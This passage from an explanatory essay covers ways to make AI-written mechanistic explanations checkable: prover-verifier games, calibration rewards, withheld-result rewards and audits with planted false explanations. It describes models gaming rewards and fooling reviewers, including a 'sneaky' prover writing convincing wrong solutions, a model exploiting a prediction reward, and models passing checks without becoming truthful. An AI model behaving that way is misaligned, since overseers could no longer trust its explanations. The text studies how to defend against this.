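McCormick proposed the card but did not test whether it helps reviewers make better decisions. He did simulate the value of discriminating data, using Gregor Mendel's experiments on inheritance in peas. He trained 60 small neural networks to predict the offspring's traits from the parents' appearance. Networks trained on only one kind of cross could fit their data almost equally well and still disagree about another kind. Their average disagreement, which would be zero if their predicted probabilities matched, was 0.095. When he added other crosses and labelled each one, it fell to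 0.029.

An AI system could help with the card's last entry. Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *ATLAS*. It generates rival mechanistic models of behaviour and designs the experiments that best distinguish them. The researchers tested it on simulated learners whose true mechanisms they knew.

A model could also learn to fill in cards in ways that please reviewers. It might list only weak rival explanations, or propose, as its test, looking for carbon on the used catalyst. A coked catalyst would pass that test, but so might one that had mainly sintered, since carbon built up on all four copper catalysts described earlier. Reviewers would have to check what each explanation predicts for the proposed test, and reject the card if the predictions are the same.

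### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, changed the reward so that a model had to be both correct and easy to check. They used grade-school mathematics problems and repeated these steps over several rounds:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained a much larger model, the prover, in two roles. In its "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.
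3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that the same trick would be less likely to work again.

People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training only for correct answers made solutions so hard to follow that people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the original model's, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained purely for correctness.

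Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, while still retraining the verifier each round on correctness labels. The verifier became harder to fool, but people's judgments did not improve significantly. This comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws, so it is only weak evidence that convincingness alone is the wrong thing to reward even when the verifier keeps learning.

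A later method avoids most of the loss in accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to solve problems, then trained a second to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the original method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. A rewritten solution could also be convincing and correct without reflecting how the solver reached its answer.

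Both methods need an answer key to train the verifier. For catalysts, that would be a collection of past cases in which someone had measured the particles. Even then, the helpful prover could write "coke blocked the active sites" about a coked catalyst, and the sneaky prover could write the same words about a sintered one with the same rate curve. A verifier that saw only the curve and the explanation could not accept one and reject the other unless the explanation had to include a measurement that differs between the two catalysts.

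### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that can't tell coke from sintering should at least report how unsure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward was

1 − (q − 1)² if the answer was correct, and −q² if it was wrong.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The average reward is then

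p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term disappears when the model reports its true chance of being right, so reporting that chance gives the highest average reward. The average reward is then p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. If coke has a 60% chance of being the cause, a model that answers coke gets an average reward of 0.36 by reporting 60%, but only 0.24 by reporting 95%. An ordinary reward for correct answers gives an average of 0.6 in both cases.

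A logarithmic penalty also encourages a model to report its confidence honestly, but a deliberately wrong answer can earn the most reward. Under that penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could earn zero by giving an absurd answer and reporting no confidence in it.

On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the new reward cut the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model trained only to be correct. On unfamiliar types of questions, the error was still 0.21, but less than half the other model's. In a variant for mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration but made the model much less accurate on other subjects.

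Later work has adapted the idea in ways that would suit the engineer. The model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) can decline to answer when its confidence is below a chosen threshold. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends calibration rewards to sets of possible answers, such as "coke 60%, sintering 40%". *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while still reasoning.

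Calibration rewards work only if explanations are scored on whether they are true. If they are scored on whether a reviewer accepted them, the same formula trains the model to predict acceptance. An explanation that names coke as the cause and convinces 80% of reviewers would get the highest expected reward with a stated confidence of 80%, even if coke was the cause in only half of such cases. Even good calibration doesn't identify a mechanism, as McCormick points out. A model that always reports even odds on coke and sintering might be perfectly calibrated, but the engineer would still need to measure the particles to find out which was the cause.

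### Rewarding predictions of withheld results

Developers could also withhold some results and reward a model for explanations that predict them, much as MechHypoBench scores explanations. For catalysts, the reward would depend on how well a separate reader could predict the particle sizes from the explanation. Using such scores to train models that write mechanistic explanations is still a proposal.

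*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports the closest trial. A model received a research goal and two ideas, wrote its reasoning and predicted which idea had worked better in practice. It was rewarded for a correct prediction and proper formatting. When the researchers used this reward alone, the model exploited it and wrote incomplete reasoning. They solved this by first training the model on examples of reasoning, partly to teach it a style of scientific argument.

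That reward depended on the prediction but not the reasoning, so a model could earn it by picking the right idea for a bad reason and presenting that reason in a convincing scientific style. To reward a true mechanism, developers would have to derive the prediction from the explanation and choose results that would differ under the rival mechanisms, such as the particle sizes rather than next month's reaction rate.

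Real results also take a lot of compute. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose ways of improving other models, and testing each proposal would require a new training run. The researchers therefore use another language model to predict how much each proposal would help, and reward the predicted gain. They base the predictions on records of real experiments, but later add proposals with only predicted results to those records. This makes training practical but brings back the original problem, since a proposal can earn reward by looking good to the predicting model without being tested.

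### Planting false mechanisms

None of these changes removes the need to measure how often reviewers accept false explanations. The most direct way to measure this is to plant false explanations among those they review. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a similar method to test AI proof checkers. The researchers inserted random errors into some proofs that were correct by construction, then tested 24 models on a collection that also included AI-written proofs. They measured leniency separately because overall accuracy can hide it. If 90% of proofs are correct, for example, a checker that accepts every proof is 90% accurate.

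An audit of reviewers who judge mechanistic explanations could use 100 old cases with known causes. An organizer would attach a true explanation to 50 of them and a false one to the other 50, match the two sets for length and style, and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work. Suppose the reviewers accept 40 of the true explanations and 30 of the false ones. The organizer then repeats the audit with new cases, and each explanation must now include a prediction that is inconsistent with the main rival explanation. Suppose the reviewers see the result of testing that prediction before they decide, and accept 36 of the true explanations and 9 of the false ones.

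| | Ordinary review | With a discriminating prediction |
|---|---|---|
| True explanations accepted | 40 of 50 (80%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| False explanations accepted | 30 of 50 (60%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.3 | 4 |
| Chance that an accepted explanation is true, if 10% are true before review | 13% | 31% |

If 100 of 1,000 explanations were true, ordinary review would accept 80 true ones and 540 false ones. The new rule would accept 72 true ones and 162 false ones. Accepting eight fewer true explanations and 378 fewer false ones is worthwhile unless true explanations are extremely valuable or the tests are very expensive.

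Even so, more than two thirds of the accepted explanations would be false. A second check with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the true share to 64%, but only if its errors were unrelated to the first check's errors.

An audit of this size is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 4 runs from about 2.2 to 7.4, so the chance that an accepted explanation is true could be from 19% to 45%. For ordinary review, the interval runs from 1.02 to 1.7, which barely excludes 1, the ratio at which acceptance would carry no information about whether an explanation is true.

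### How the checks can fail

The planted explanations may be easier to spot than a trained model's own mistakes. Suppose reviewers using the new rule accept 72% of true explanations and 18% of the planted falsehoods, but 54% of the false explanations that the model writes after approval training. The audit reported a likelihood ratio of 4 for the new rule, but the ratio for the model's explanations is then 72/54, or about 1.3, which is no better than that of ordinary review in the audit.

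The best planted falsehoods would therefore come from the model under test, working on cases whose causes the organizer knows. A sneaky prover could supply harder ones. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Its later ones tended to have a single subtle flaw, and people became worse at catching the mistakes, though this result also comes from a flawed pilot study. The organizer would have to repeat the audit with new falsehoods after each round of training.

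Once a check affects the reward, a model can learn to pass it without becoming more truthful, for example by making only predictions that are almost certain to come true. Fixing one weakness can also push a model towards another, as when the penalty on long answers made a model more confident. Developers can protect an audit by keeping its cases and results out of training, but this protects it only partly if they keep adjusting the training until its results look good.

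Sometimes nobody can run a test that distinguishes between the mechanisms, for example because the engineer has already thrown the catalyst away and there are no particles to measure. The defensible answer is then what McCormick calls a multiplicity statement, which lists the mechanisms that still fit and the conclusions that hold under all of them. For this catalyst, the mechanisms would include deposits, sintering and every mixture that satisfies the equation on the card.

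Such a list can also mislead if it is incomplete, as the models' lists often were in the HypoSpace puzzles. A reviewer should check for missing rival explanations as well as false ones. But a good list can still be useful even if it doesn't settle the cause. Whether the cause was coke or sintering, the catalyst had lost half its exposed metal surface, and a fresh one would restore the rate. The engineer can't tell from the list whether burning off deposits would have saved the old catalyst, or whether running the reactor cooler would make the next one last longer.
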